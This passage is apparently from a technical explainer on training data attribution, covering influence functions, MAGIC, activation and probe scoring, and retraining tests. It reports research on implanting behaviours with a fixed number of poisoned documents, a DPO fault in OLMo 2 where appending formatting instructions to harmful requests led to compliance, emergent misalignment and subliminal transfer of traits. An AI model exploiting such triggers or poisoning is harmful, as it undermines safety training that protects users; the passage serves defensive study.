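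The size of the smallest decisive set also depends on whether the developer drops examples or flips their labels. Suppose a vote ends 51 to 49. Dropping two of the winner's votes leaves a tie, so reversing the result takes three, or 3 percent of all votes. Flipping a vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the loser, so two flips, or 2 percent, are enough.

Every vote in this example has the same leverage, and any three of the 51 would be decisive. A small decisive set can therefore mean that a few examples are unusually powerful, or only that the result was close.

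### A few votes at the top of a leaderboard

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied this method to public leaderboards in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A Bradley-Terry model then gives each language model a score θ, so that model i beats model j with probability σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ is the logistic function. The researchers searched for votes whose removal would swap first and second place, and confirmed every swap by recomputing the scores.

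| Leaderboard | Judge | Preferences dropped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

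Dropping three votes also changed which models were in Chatbot Arena's top five. The two votes that decided first place were unusual because in each, a GPT-4 model lost to a model ranked below 40th. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's rankings are more robust because experts judged answers to carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also ranks only six models, and how easily first place changes depends heavily on the gap between the top two scores, so wider gaps may explain part of the difference.

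These results concern rankings, not the conduct of a trained model. A tiny change in score can make two nearly tied models swap places, but a change that small would barely move a harmful-answer rate. Developers also use the Bradley-Terry model to train reward models for RLHF, so a few preferences might matter there too, but the study didn't train any reward models.

### Learning from many random subsets

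Datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimate effects from whole subsets instead of single deletions. Researchers train many models, each on a random subset of the data, and measure the same behaviour in each. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the behaviour from which examples were present:

predicted behaviour = b + Σ cᵢ, summed over the examples i in the subset

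The coefficient cᵢ is roughly the average effect of including example i alongside a random selection of the others, so duplicates get some credit. For the two identical documents, let the behaviour be 1 if the model knows the fact and 0 if it doesn't. If each subset contains a random half of the data, one document makes a difference only when the other is absent, which happens half the time, so each gets a coefficient of 0.5. The datamodel correctly predicts that removing both documents lowers the behaviour by 1, but wrongly predicts that removing one lowers it by 0.5. If the subsets contained 90 percent of the data, each coefficient would be only 0.1, and the predicted effect of removing both would be 0.2 instead of 1.

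Fitting a datamodel takes a lot of compute because the regression has a coefficient for every training example and each observation requires a full training run, so researchers more often use random subsets to test other methods. The standard test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, they remove a fixed share of the training data at random, retrain, and record the behaviour measure. They repeat this for many subsets, use the attribution method to predict each result, usually by adding up its scores for the removed examples, and take the rank correlation between the predictions and the results. A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets correctly, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

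A method with a high LDS can still misjudge the size of effects, because rank correlation ignores scale: it can score 1 while predicting changes ten times too large. The test also removes sets of examples chosen at random. If each set contains 1 percent of the data, only about one set in 10,000 contains both members of a given pair of duplicates, so the test hardly ever includes the small, carefully chosen sets that matter most here. Researchers can test those sets by deleting the top-ranked examples and retraining, as Paulo and colleagues did with data that causes emergent misalignment.

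### Differentiating through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute how a behaviour measure responds to each example's weight without assuming that training reached a minimum. Training is a chain of updates, each of which turns one state (the parameters plus the optimizer's running averages) into the next. An example's weight w affects the final behaviour f through every update that used the example, so the chain rule gives

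df/dw = Σₜ (∂f/∂sₜ₊₁) × (∂sₜ₊₁/∂w)

Here sₜ₊₁ is the state after update t, and the last factor covers only the weight's direct effect on that update. The algorithm starts with the finished model and works backwards. At each update it reloads the state and the batch of examples, adds each example's contribution to a running total, and computes how f depends on the state one step earlier.

This derivative describes the actual training run, with its initial parameters, data order and stopping point. It therefore avoids most of the mismatches that Bae and colleagues found between influence functions and retraining, though the linearisation error remains.

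Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC achieved an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier with a random 1 percent of its training images removed, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. Its predictions became less accurate as they removed more data. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) retested MAGIC on the same type of image classifier and got 0.91 with 1 percent removed and 0.78 with 5 percent. On a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, it scored above 0.99 at both levels. In all these tests, the behaviour was the loss on a single test item, which is much narrower than a model's overall conduct.

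MAGIC takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model. It also needs a separate backward pass for each behaviour, so studying hundreds of behaviours takes a lot of computation. A single pass can handle any weighted sum of behaviours, so to study 500 test items, Chen and colleagues ran 50 or 100 passes on well-chosen sums and reconstructed the individual scores. With 1 percent of the data removed, 50 passes gave an LDS of 0.34 for the image classifier and 0.39 for the language model, and 100 passes gave 0.45 and 0.55. Both settings are much less accurate than running all 500 passes. But a developer interested in one broad measure, such as an average over many prompts, can average first and run a single pass at full accuracy.

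The training process must also respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, and many standard setups don't. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred preliminary training steps usually fixed this, but the method then can't attribute any effect to the data used in those steps.

None of this solves the problem of duplicates. MAGIC computes each example's derivative exactly, then predicts the effect of a set by adding them. In the six-point line, each duplicate's exact derivative is 0.006, the same value the influence formula gives.

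### Adding the interactions back

Two groups of researchers published corrections for this in 2026. Heo and colleagues add a term for every pair of examples in the set. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ) be the estimated direction in which removing example i moves the parameters, and let H_f be the Hessian of the behaviour measure. The effect of removing a set S is then approximately

(1/N) Σᵢ ∇fᵀuᵢ + (1/2N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢᵀ H_f uⱼ, with i and j running over S

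The estimate of a group's joint effect has two parts. The first is the usual sum of influence scores. The second is a correction for pairs of examples, and a pair contributes a large positive amount to it when the two examples move the parameters in directions that affect the behaviour in similar ways. In six small experiments, the correction raised the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of actual retraining by as much as 0.67. The researchers deliberately built the test groups from similar examples, so the gain for random groups would probably be smaller.

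They also used the correction to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. For each of seven tasks, they picked 13,534 of about 270,000 instruction examples, choosing one at a time and penalising those that overlapped with earlier choices. This method's average score on the tasks was 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for the examples with the highest ordinary influence scores. On school mathematics problems, choosing by ordinary influence gave 19 percent correct answers and random selection gave 47 percent, so a set of the best individual examples can evidently be worse than a random one. The corrected method reached 53 percent, but simpler methods that selected text resembling the test problems reached about 58 percent.

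This correction would not help with the six-point line, because the slope is itself one of the parameters, so H_f is zero and the extra term vanishes. The duplicates mask each other because removing both also removes most of the curvature that held the slope in place. Choi and colleagues account for this lost curvature by rescaling the estimated movement. For the six points, without damping, the rescaling multiplies the summed estimate of 0.012 by 64 and gives the exact answer, 0.781.

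For larger groups, the method splits the examples into two clusters and rescales each cluster's contribution separately. Compared with a single rescaling, this raised the median R² (the share of variation that the predictions explain) from 0.891 to 0.945 for a logistic regression with 30 percent of the data removed, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for an image classifier with 1 percent removed. These tests compared the predictions with the PBRF, not with actual retraining, so they don't show that using two clusters predicts the results of retraining better.

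### Effects that vary from run to run

MAGIC estimates how one particular model would have differed if its training data had changed and every random choice had stayed the same. A developer who plans to retrain with a new seed needs to know the effect of a data change across seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest repeating the calculation with several seeds and averaging the results.

Removing examples can change the results of individual training runs in important ways without changing the average. Suppose every run produces a model with a 20 percent harmful-answer rate. After some examples are removed, half the runs produce models with a rate of 0 and half produce models with a rate of 40 percent. The average is still 20 percent, so those examples have zero leverage by the definition used so far, but a developer who trains and releases a single model now has a 50 percent risk of releasing one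 with twice the original rate.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat the outcome as a distribution over training runs and try to predict how the whole distribution depends on the data. They found training examples that drastically changed the distribution of a measurement without necessarily changing its mean. They also showed that influence functions emerge as a limit of differentiating through training, even when the loss isn't convex. This justifies influence functions without assuming the single minimum used in the usual derivation.

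Checking such predictions takes a lot of retraining. An experiment in *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effects of deleting 50 examples, one at a time, from a training set of only 1,024 sequences. Averaging over 50 seeds required training 50 models on the full set and 2,500 models with one example missing.

### Fixed numbers and fixed shares

In a vote with a fixed percentage margin, the number of votes needed to reverse the result grows with the electorate. Dropping three of the winner's votes reverses a 51 to 49 result, but reversing 5,100 to 4,900 takes 201. The number of training documents needed to change a model's behaviour may not grow with the dataset in this way. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a roughly fixed number of documents, rather than a fixed share of the data, was enough to implant a behaviour in models of different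 sizes.

One possible explanation is that little else in the data affected the implanted behaviour. Similarly, the two points at input 15 would keep nearly all their control over the slope if the fit had 40 points near the origin instead of four, because points near the origin barely constrain the line at input 15. But broad conduct, such as honesty or politeness, presumably depends on a great many examples. These would counteract a few documents pushing the other way, so the same fixed number might well be too few to change that conduct. The finding also concerns documents that somebody added to produce a behaviour. Testing whether a model's existing conduct depends on an equally small set requires removing or rewriting data that is already there.

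## Scoring training data by activations, probes and language-model judges

A developer can also score training data without gradients or a Hessian, by comparing activations or having a language model grade each example. A high score from either method is only a reason to suspect an example until someone alters it and retrains the model.

### Matching activation differences

At each layer, a model represents every token as a vector of activations. Averaging these vectors over a response gives one vector for the whole response. Suppose a model has picked up a new habit during preference training, and the developer still has the checkpoint from just before. The developer can then rank the preference pairs in four steps:

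1. Collect prompts that the two checkpoints answer differently, and run both answers through the earlier checkpoint. Subtract the old answer's vector from the new answer's, then average these differences over all the prompts. The result is the behaviour vector, b.
2. Run the chosen and rejected responses of each preference pair through the same checkpoint, and subtract the rejected response's vector from the chosen one's. Call this difference d.
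3. Compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors, (b · d) / (|b| |d|).
4. Sort the pairs by this score.

Training on a pair pushes the model roughly in the direction of d, so a pair whose d points the same way as b is a plausible cause of the new habit.

Here is the calculation with only two activations. Let the old answer be (1, 2) and the new one (5, 5), so b = (4, 3), which has length 5. In pair A, the chosen response is (6, 7) and the rejected one (3, 3), so d = (3, 4), also of length 5:

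score of A = (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96

In pair B, the chosen response is (14, 1) and the rejected one (2, 6), so d = (12, −5), which has length 13:

score of B = (4 × 12 − 3 × 5) / (5 × 13) = 33/65 = 0.51

A ranks first even though B has the larger dot product, because cosine similarity ignores length. For the same reason, a pair whose responses barely differ, with d = (0.04, 0.03), would get a perfect score of 1.

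Switching the labels in pair A reverses d and changes its score to −0.96. Switching the labels of a top-ranked pair should therefore have a larger effect than deleting it, because switching reverses the pair's contribution instead of only removing it.

### A formatting request that led to harmful answers

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used this procedure on a fault that nobody had planted. It arose during the DPO training of OLMo 2 7B, an open model that Ai2 released with its training data and intermediate checkpoints. They first noticed the fault on harmful requests in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations. These requests ended with a harmless instruction about length, tone or format. Asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, the checkpoints from before and after DPO both refused every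 time. With "(no more than 50 words)" added, the earlier checkpoint still always refused, but the later one complied 95 percent of the time. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

To build the behaviour vector, Xiao and Aranguri had the language model Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests, then added one to three formatting instructions to each. They kept the 150 requests for which only the later checkpoint gave a harmful answer, and only with the instructions attached. Before ranking any data, they tested the vector by adding it to the earlier checkpoint's activations. The checkpoint began to comply with harmful requests that carried a formatting instruction, but hardly at all with the same requests alone. This is good evidence that the vector represents this particular fault rather than harmful answers in general.

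They then scored all 378,000 preference pairs. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with an explicit or demeaning request and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the labels were reversed. The dataset therefore favored compliance with some requests and refusal of similar ones, probably because of how Ai2 had built it. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric, and the answer with the highest grade became the chosen response. If following the user's instructions earns a high grade, a compliant answer can easily outscore a refusal.

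Xiao and Aranguri either deleted the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8 percent of the data, or switched their labels, then repeated the DPO training from the earlier checkpoint. On 120 prompts from the real conversations, deleting the pairs reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63 percent relative to training on the full dataset, and switching their labels reduced it by 78 percent. Switching slightly lowered the model's score on school mathematics, and both changes made it slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

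A third intervention dropped every pair containing a response from any of four suspect models in the pool of 20, which reduced the harmful rate by 84 percent. This was the largest reduction, but not necessarily the largest per pair removed, because the intervention would have dropped about 37 percent of the pairs if the models had contributed equally.

Xiao and Aranguri compared the activation score with random deletion and two other rankings. One ranked pairs by the difference between GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings of the two responses. The other adapted LESS, a gradient-similarity method, to preference pairs. Activations gave the largest reduction overall, but the toxicity ratings and gradients did better when the researchers deleted the smallest number of pairs. Toxicity ratings or gradients might therefore suit a developer who can alter only a few examples better.

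Scoring the dataset with activations cost about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the toxicity ratings. These figures exclude building the behaviour vector. To build it, Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 answers to each of the 8,000 requests, with and without the formatting instructions and from both checkpoints. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million answers, more than four times the number of responses in the training set. A developer who already had 150 good examples of the fault could skip this step, but otherwise it cancels the tenfold saving over gradients.

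This procedure also requires someone to have noticed the fault. Xiao and Aranguri tried to relax that requirement. They computed a separate difference vector for each of many ordinary test prompts, compared these vectors with the training pairs, and grouped the matches into clusters. Two clusters showed that the model had become more willing to answer harmful requests, although the researchers don't claim that clustering alone would have revealed the role of formatting. Ai2 (2026) describes a later attempt by Goodfire to predict such changes before training.

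### Probes and persona vectors

An SFT demonstration has no rejected response to subtract. One solution is to find a direction in activation space that represents the behaviour, then measure how far each training example's activations lie along it.

A linear probe finds this direction with a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, trained to separate the activations of texts that show the behaviour from those of texts that don't. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had a language model write responses that would score +5 or −5 on a rubric for each behaviour, and trained a probe to tell them apart. The score of a training document x was

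s(x) = ŵ · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the document's average activation vector, μ is the average over all the training documents, and ŵ is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1.

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activation space that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. Researchers prompt the model to show the trait and, separately, its opposite. A judge model scores each response for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard responses that fail either test. The persona vector is the average activation of the remaining responses that show the trait, minus the average of those that show the opposite.

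The simplest way to score a training example is to take the dot product of its activations with this vector. A better-founded score, the projection difference, first subtracts the activations of the model's own answer to the same prompt:

projection difference = v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)]

If the model already gives sycophantic answers to a prompt, training on another sycophantic answer changes it little. The subtraction therefore plays a similar role to the gap between prediction and target in Ren's analysis of gradient updates. The subtraction also takes more compute, because the model has to answer every training prompt.

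All these directions depend on the examples used to define them. If the positive examples are longer than the negative ones, the probe will partly measure length. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that different ways of eliciting a trait produced vectors that all worked for steering (adding the vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour) but represented different facets of the trait. Steering is also a weak test of whether a vector will rank data well. The earliest vectors they extracted during pretraining steered the finished model, even though their cosine similarity with the final vectors was only about 0.3. Two vectors with such low similarity could rank the same dataset very differently.

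Averaging can cause problems too. When Xiao and Aranguri looked for suspect models in the OLMo 2 pool, they made the most effective choice by comparing each pair with each of the 150 difference vectors and taking the highest score. Using the averaged vector led them to a different set of four models.

### Attributing a concept instead of an answer

The log-probability of a test answer, the usual behaviour measure for an influence function, depends partly on wording that has nothing to do with the behaviour. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI and others, replace it with the activation of a concept:

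f(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

Here v is a persona vector or another direction with a known meaning, and a(x, θ) is the model's activation on a test input x. The rest of the formula, including the inverse Hessian, stays the same. The formula now estimates how each training example affects the strength of the concept v represents inside the model, instead of the probability of a particular text.

One of Kowal and colleagues' test answers encouraged violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. They grouped the training data by topic, using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into more interpretable parts. Ordinary influence functions gave the most weight to topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence gave the most to slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, which are much closer to the "evil" trait under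 study.

Kowal and colleagues also show how to get from Concept Influence to the projection scores:

- Replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature. By the chain rule, the influence is then −vᵀMg. In this expression, g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations, and M describes how an update that changes the activations on the training example changes them on the test input.
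- Replace M with the identity as well, which leaves −v · g. The vector −g is the direction in which the activations would have to move to reduce the training loss.
- Approximate −g by the activations of the training response minus those of the model's own response. This gives the projection difference.
- Leave out the model's own response. This gives the plain dot product, which Kowal and colleagues call the vector filter.

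They describe the two projection scores as first-order approximations to Concept Influence. This is accurate in that the scores use no second derivatives, but the last three steps are simplifications with no bound on their error. Replacing M discards the most, because M has the same role as the similarity term in Ren's analysis. Without M, the scores don't reflect whether training on one kind of prompt affects answers to another.

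The approximations are much faster, but Concept Influence itself is not. These are the times for scoring 1,000 examples, without the preparatory work on the Hessian that the last two methods need:

| Method | Seconds | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 | 20.4 times |
| Projection difference | 142 | 8.2 times |
| Influence function | 1,161 | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | about 1 |

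To test accuracy, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. They then removed the top-ranked examples and retrained. For the "evil" trait in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top-ranked insecure-code examples gave an "evil" score of about 10 out of 100, compared with about 1 for the full dataset. The projection scores did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. On the mathematical mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples. This is consistent with the loss of M, because a mathematical mistake doesn't look evil and can affect the trait only through whatever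 the model shares between mathematical prompts and the test questions.

The vector filter came out ahead on a more ordinary dataset, OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5 percent that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score but an "evil" score of only 0.8.

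Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, combine activations with gradients without using the Hessian. They describe each example by its activation at the end of the prompt and a gradient at the first token of the response, then match training examples to bad answers by the similarity of these descriptions.

### Grading each example against a rubric

The most direct approach is to have a language model read and grade every training example. Rosser and Lee had Gemini 3 Flash grade examples from −5 (works against the behaviour) to 5 (reinforces it). They instructed the judge to ignore the example's topic and look for patterns in the response that might encourage the behaviour indirectly, such as accepting a false premise or avoiding disagreement. They also instructed it to give most ordinary coding answers a 0. They refined the wording of these instructions by comparing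 the judge's grades on 100 documents with those of a stronger model.

A language-model judge needs no access to the model's parameters or activations, and people can read its reasons. But it has to reread the whole dataset for each new behaviour, while a probe needs only one new dot product per example once the activations are stored. The judge was the most expensive method in both Rosser and Lee's comparison and Xiao and Aranguri's.

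A judge can only grade what it can read in the text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained on number sequences generated by another model that preferred owls came to prefer owls too. A judge reading those numbers would find no sign of the preference. Misalignment can spread in the same way.

Even when an example is obviously harmful, the severity of the harm is a poor guide to the example's effect on the model. Paulo and colleagues tested WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, on a mixture of good and bad advice. Given one bad example and one good one, it ranked the bad one as more harmful 99.98 percent of the time, while EK-FAC ranked the bad one as more influential only 92 percent of the time. Yet filtering by WildGuard's scores changed the misalignment rate no more than filtering by EK-FAC's. The researchers also had a language model grade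 bad advice for qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and potential for harm. Only wrongness and overconfidence correlated even moderately with influence.

A judge also gives an example the same grade regardless of which model will train on it, although the example's effect can vary between models. For bad advice about cars, Paulo and colleagues found rank correlations of mostly 0.3 to 0.6 between the influence scores of different models. For career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Two training runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so chance explains only part of the disagreement.

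### Something always ranks first

Sorting a dataset by any score puts some example at the top, even if none of the examples caused the behaviour. If each difference vector were 4,096 random numbers, the best match among 378,000 would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.07. The top pair in the OLMo 2 data scored 0.59, far too high to be a chance match between random vectors. But real responses also share features such as length and tone, which can produce a high score without contributing to the behaviour.

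*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which training on documents that strongly activated misalignment-related features caused little misalignment. The researchers identified sparse-autoencoder features that made models misaligned when amplified, then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated them. The top documents seemed likely to cause misalignment, and many were stories about villains and domination. For three of the features, the researchers turned highly ranked documents into prompt-response pairs, keeping the human-written content, and fine-tuned models on them. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 percent, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time.

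When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new prompts and responses inspired by the same documents, the rate reached 10.4 percent, with fewer than 10 percent of answers incoherent. Pairs inspired by random documents gave a rate of 4.0 percent in the same model. The subject matter therefore had some effect, but so did the form of the text, and ranking documents by how strongly they activate a feature can't show whether their form will teach the model anything.

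Rosser and Lee found a similar mismatch between examples' ranks and their effect on the model in ordinary SFT data. All their scores could pick out harmful examples the researchers had planted. But for broad habits, such as presenting both sides of an argument, deleting the top-ranked examples rarely changed the model more than deleting random ones.

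## Testing a ranking by deleting or rewriting data and retraining

A ranking of training examples is a prediction about what would happen if somebody changed the data. The direct way to check it is to change the data and train again:

1. Score the examples for one behaviour and sort them.
2. Alter the top k percent, for instance by deleting them, and retrain from the same starting model with several seeds.
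3. Alter a random k percent in the same way and retrain with the same number of seeds.
4. Compare the average behaviour measure in the two groups of models.

Researchers often alter the bottom k percent as well. If the ranking works, deleting the top examples should weaken the behaviour, and deleting the bottom ones should leave it unchanged or strengthen it. The difference between those two results is easier to detect than the difference between either one and the result of deleting random examples.

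If deleting the top-ranked examples changes the model's behaviour more than deleting random ones, the ranking contains information about the effects of deletion for that model and behaviour measure. Deleting some other set might still have a larger effect, and the scores may be wrong about the sizes of the effects.

A ranking's failure to beat random deletion is harder to interpret. The ranking may be wrong, but even a perfect ranking would fail if every example contributed about equally, if the remaining examples could teach the behaviour just as well, or if the model had learned the behaviour before this stage of training. Training with too few random seeds can also hide a real difference. Two further experiments help to distinguish these cases. As a positive control, researchers can run the same scoring methods on data where they already know which examples cause the behaviour. They can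 also train on the top-ranked examples alone to test whether those examples are enough to produce the behaviour, even if it persists without them.

### Strong and weak examples of bad advice

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, all of them bad. They then put 44 questions to the model, ranging from what it would do as ruler of the world to how to put out burning oil. Another model scored ten answers to each question from 0 to 9, and an answer below 3 counted as misaligned. More than 95 percent of the original model's answers were aligned. After fine-tuning, about 45 percent were misaligned. These are the averages after deleting a fifth of the examples, with twelve training runs per condition:

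| Examples deleted | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The examples clearly differ in their effects, and WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, captured only part of the difference. Gradient similarity did nearly as well as EK-FAC, so accounting for curvature added little here.

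Deleting bad advice from the training data can make a model worse. One top-ranked example tells a mobile developer to wait for NASA to offer a job as lead scientist, while one bottom-ranked example points an engineer with 14 years' experience to a free beginners' course, which is unhelpful but mild. Perhaps the mild examples dilute the absurd ones, though Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

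They also trained models on small subsets alone. A random 5 percent of the data, or 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset. One selected 5 percent produced a misalignment rate of up to 60 percent, and another only 20 percent. An example's effect depends heavily on what else is in the data. Deleting the 1,180 most influential examples lowered the rate by about 0.004 percentage points per example. Training the original model on 295 random examples raised it by more than 0.13 points per example, about thirty times as much. Because so many examples teach much the same thing, each one appears to have little effect in a deletion test.

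Paulo and colleagues then split the ranked data into ten equal bins and trained on each bin separately. The most influential bin gave a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth of the data, and the least influential bin gave a rate about 20 points below it. The rate generally fell from the most to the least influential bin, though not at every step. Influence in this dataset therefore varies gradually and isn't confined to a few examples.

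When the researchers repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of updates constant, the results hardly changed. The ranking also didn't require having all the test questions in advance, since scores computed from half of them worked about as well. Part of the effect seems to come from how well the model learned the narrow task, which was giving bad career advice. Training on only the least influential 20 percent reduced such advice from about 95 percent of answers to just under 80 percent.

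A ranking computed on one model worked only partly for another. When the researchers filtered OLMo's training data using scores from Qwen and Llama models, the difference in effect between deleting the top-ranked and bottom-ranked examples was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. In one pairing of Qwen 2.5 models, using the other model's scores produced about half the difference that the model's own scores did. Scores from a model in the same family did not reliably work better than scores from a model in a different family.

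### Ordinary assistant habits

Rosser and Lee ran the test on behaviours that nobody had planted. They started from OLMo 3 7B after midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training that focuses on mathematics, code, reasoning and instructions. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1 percent sample of the developers' SFT data, and studied seven behaviours that became more common, including presenting both sides of an argument, telling distressed users that their feelings are valid, and refusing requests.

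They ranked the examples using EK-FAC, activations, probes or a language-model judge, deleted the top 10 or 25 percent, and retrained. This clearly beat random deletion only for the habit of refusing. For the habit of presenting both sides, they also deleted examples in stages, following the judge's grades. The habit became less common, but no faster than under random deletion.

Bad scoring methods would produce the same result, so Rosser and Lee ran a positive control. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, which produced emergent misalignment, and had each method choose 6,000 examples to delete:

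| Method | Misalignment rate after retraining | Risky examples among the 6,000 deleted |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 18.7% | 0 |
| Random | 13.9% | 3,019 |
| EK-FAC | 12.2% | 4,249 |
| Activations | 6.1% | 4,058 |
| Probe | 2.7% | 4,583 |
| Language-model judge | 0% | 5,837 |
| Known labels | 0% | 6,000 |

Rosser and Lee's conclusion that their methods work is fair for the judge and the probe but doubtful for EK-FAC. Each rate comes from 800 answers, so the difference of 1.8 points between EK-FAC and random deletion has a standard error of about 1.7 points from sampling the answers, before counting any variation between training runs. EK-FAC's failure on ordinary habits is therefore weak evidence about where those habits come from. The judge did well, but its task was easy because risky financial advice is recognisable on sight. An example that indirectly encourages even-handed answers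 may not be.

Two other experiments don't depend on the rankings. When Rosser and Lee trained only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, many of the habits still appeared. When they removed the bold markers from training examples, the share of answers containing bold type did not fall.

Deleting the top-ranked examples reduced refusal, and adding the top-ranked quarter to the coding data brought it back, as one would expect if the model had learned refusal from particular examples.

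### Habits from earlier training, or from all the data

Rosser and Lee favor the explanation that fine-tuning elicits most of these habits rather than teaching them. On this view, the model learned how an assistant typically behaves during earlier training, and almost any assistant-like data then moves it into that role and brings out all the habits together. Deleting SFT data therefore wouldn't help much, because the model had already learned the habits.

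To test whether fine-tuning only elicits habits a model already has, the researchers took answers in which the developers' finished model showed a habit, cut each one off just before the habit appeared, and had other models continue it. The midtrained model also showed most of the habits, except refusal and validating feelings, which fine-tuning seems to have taught. If elicitation fully explained the deletion results, deletion should have worked on both exceptions, but it worked only on refusal.

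The midtraining data also overlaps with the SFT data, because it includes Tülu 3, an earlier instruction dataset that the developers reused to build the SFT mixture. Rosser and Lee therefore repeated some experiments from the checkpoint before midtraining. This model needed four times as much training to act as a coherent assistant, and it then showed mostly the same habits. Training it on a narrow domain reproduced the full model's habits less closely than before, which suggests that midtraining supplied some of those habits.

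Another possibility is that the SFT data does teach the habits, but through faint signals in nearly every example, so deleting a tenth of the data would leave nine tenths of the signal. One commenter on the post suggested that the features that strengthen a persona are spread through the text in ways nobody can interpret, and compared the result with an earlier experiment in which a preference for Catholicism survived the removal of every suspicious example. The research team replied that the earlier result more likely came from slight differences in meaning that an expert on Catholicism could still spot.

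The team agreed with one critic that the results don't apply to filtering pretraining data. Another commenter tried to replicate the bold-type experiment, which had removed bold only from coding data, and found that removing it from the right examples did help. The midtrained model in the replication already used bold in 69 percent of answers, compared with 29 percent in the original, although the two sets of questions may have differed. The bold-type result is probably the least secure of Rosser and Lee's findings.

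### Rewriting examples that deletion barely affects

Both studies delete data, but a developer who can alter feedback could also change what an example teaches. Luo and colleagues tested both options. They fine-tuned four open models on 64,000 instruction examples and studied abstention, which means declining to answer unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to select the 1,600 examples (2.5 percent) predicted to encourage abstention most and the 1,600 predicted to discourage it most. They then retrained after deleting each set, doubling its weight, or replacing its responses while keeping the prompts.

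Deletion and doubling had weak and inconsistent effects. Neither reliably outperformed the same change applied to random examples, and both sometimes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Other weights and other numbers of examples didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

Rewriting did. The researchers replaced the responses with short statements that the model could not give a reliable answer, drawn from a pool of 80. These are the percentages of unanswerable questions on which each model then abstained:

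| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | "Encouraging" examples rewritten | "Discouraging" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

For OLMo 2 7B, rewriting the "discouraging" examples raised abstention by 16.4 points, about five times the 3.3-point increase from rewriting random examples. Rewriting the responses to express willingness to comply reduced abstention. The effect generally grew as the researchers rewrote more examples.

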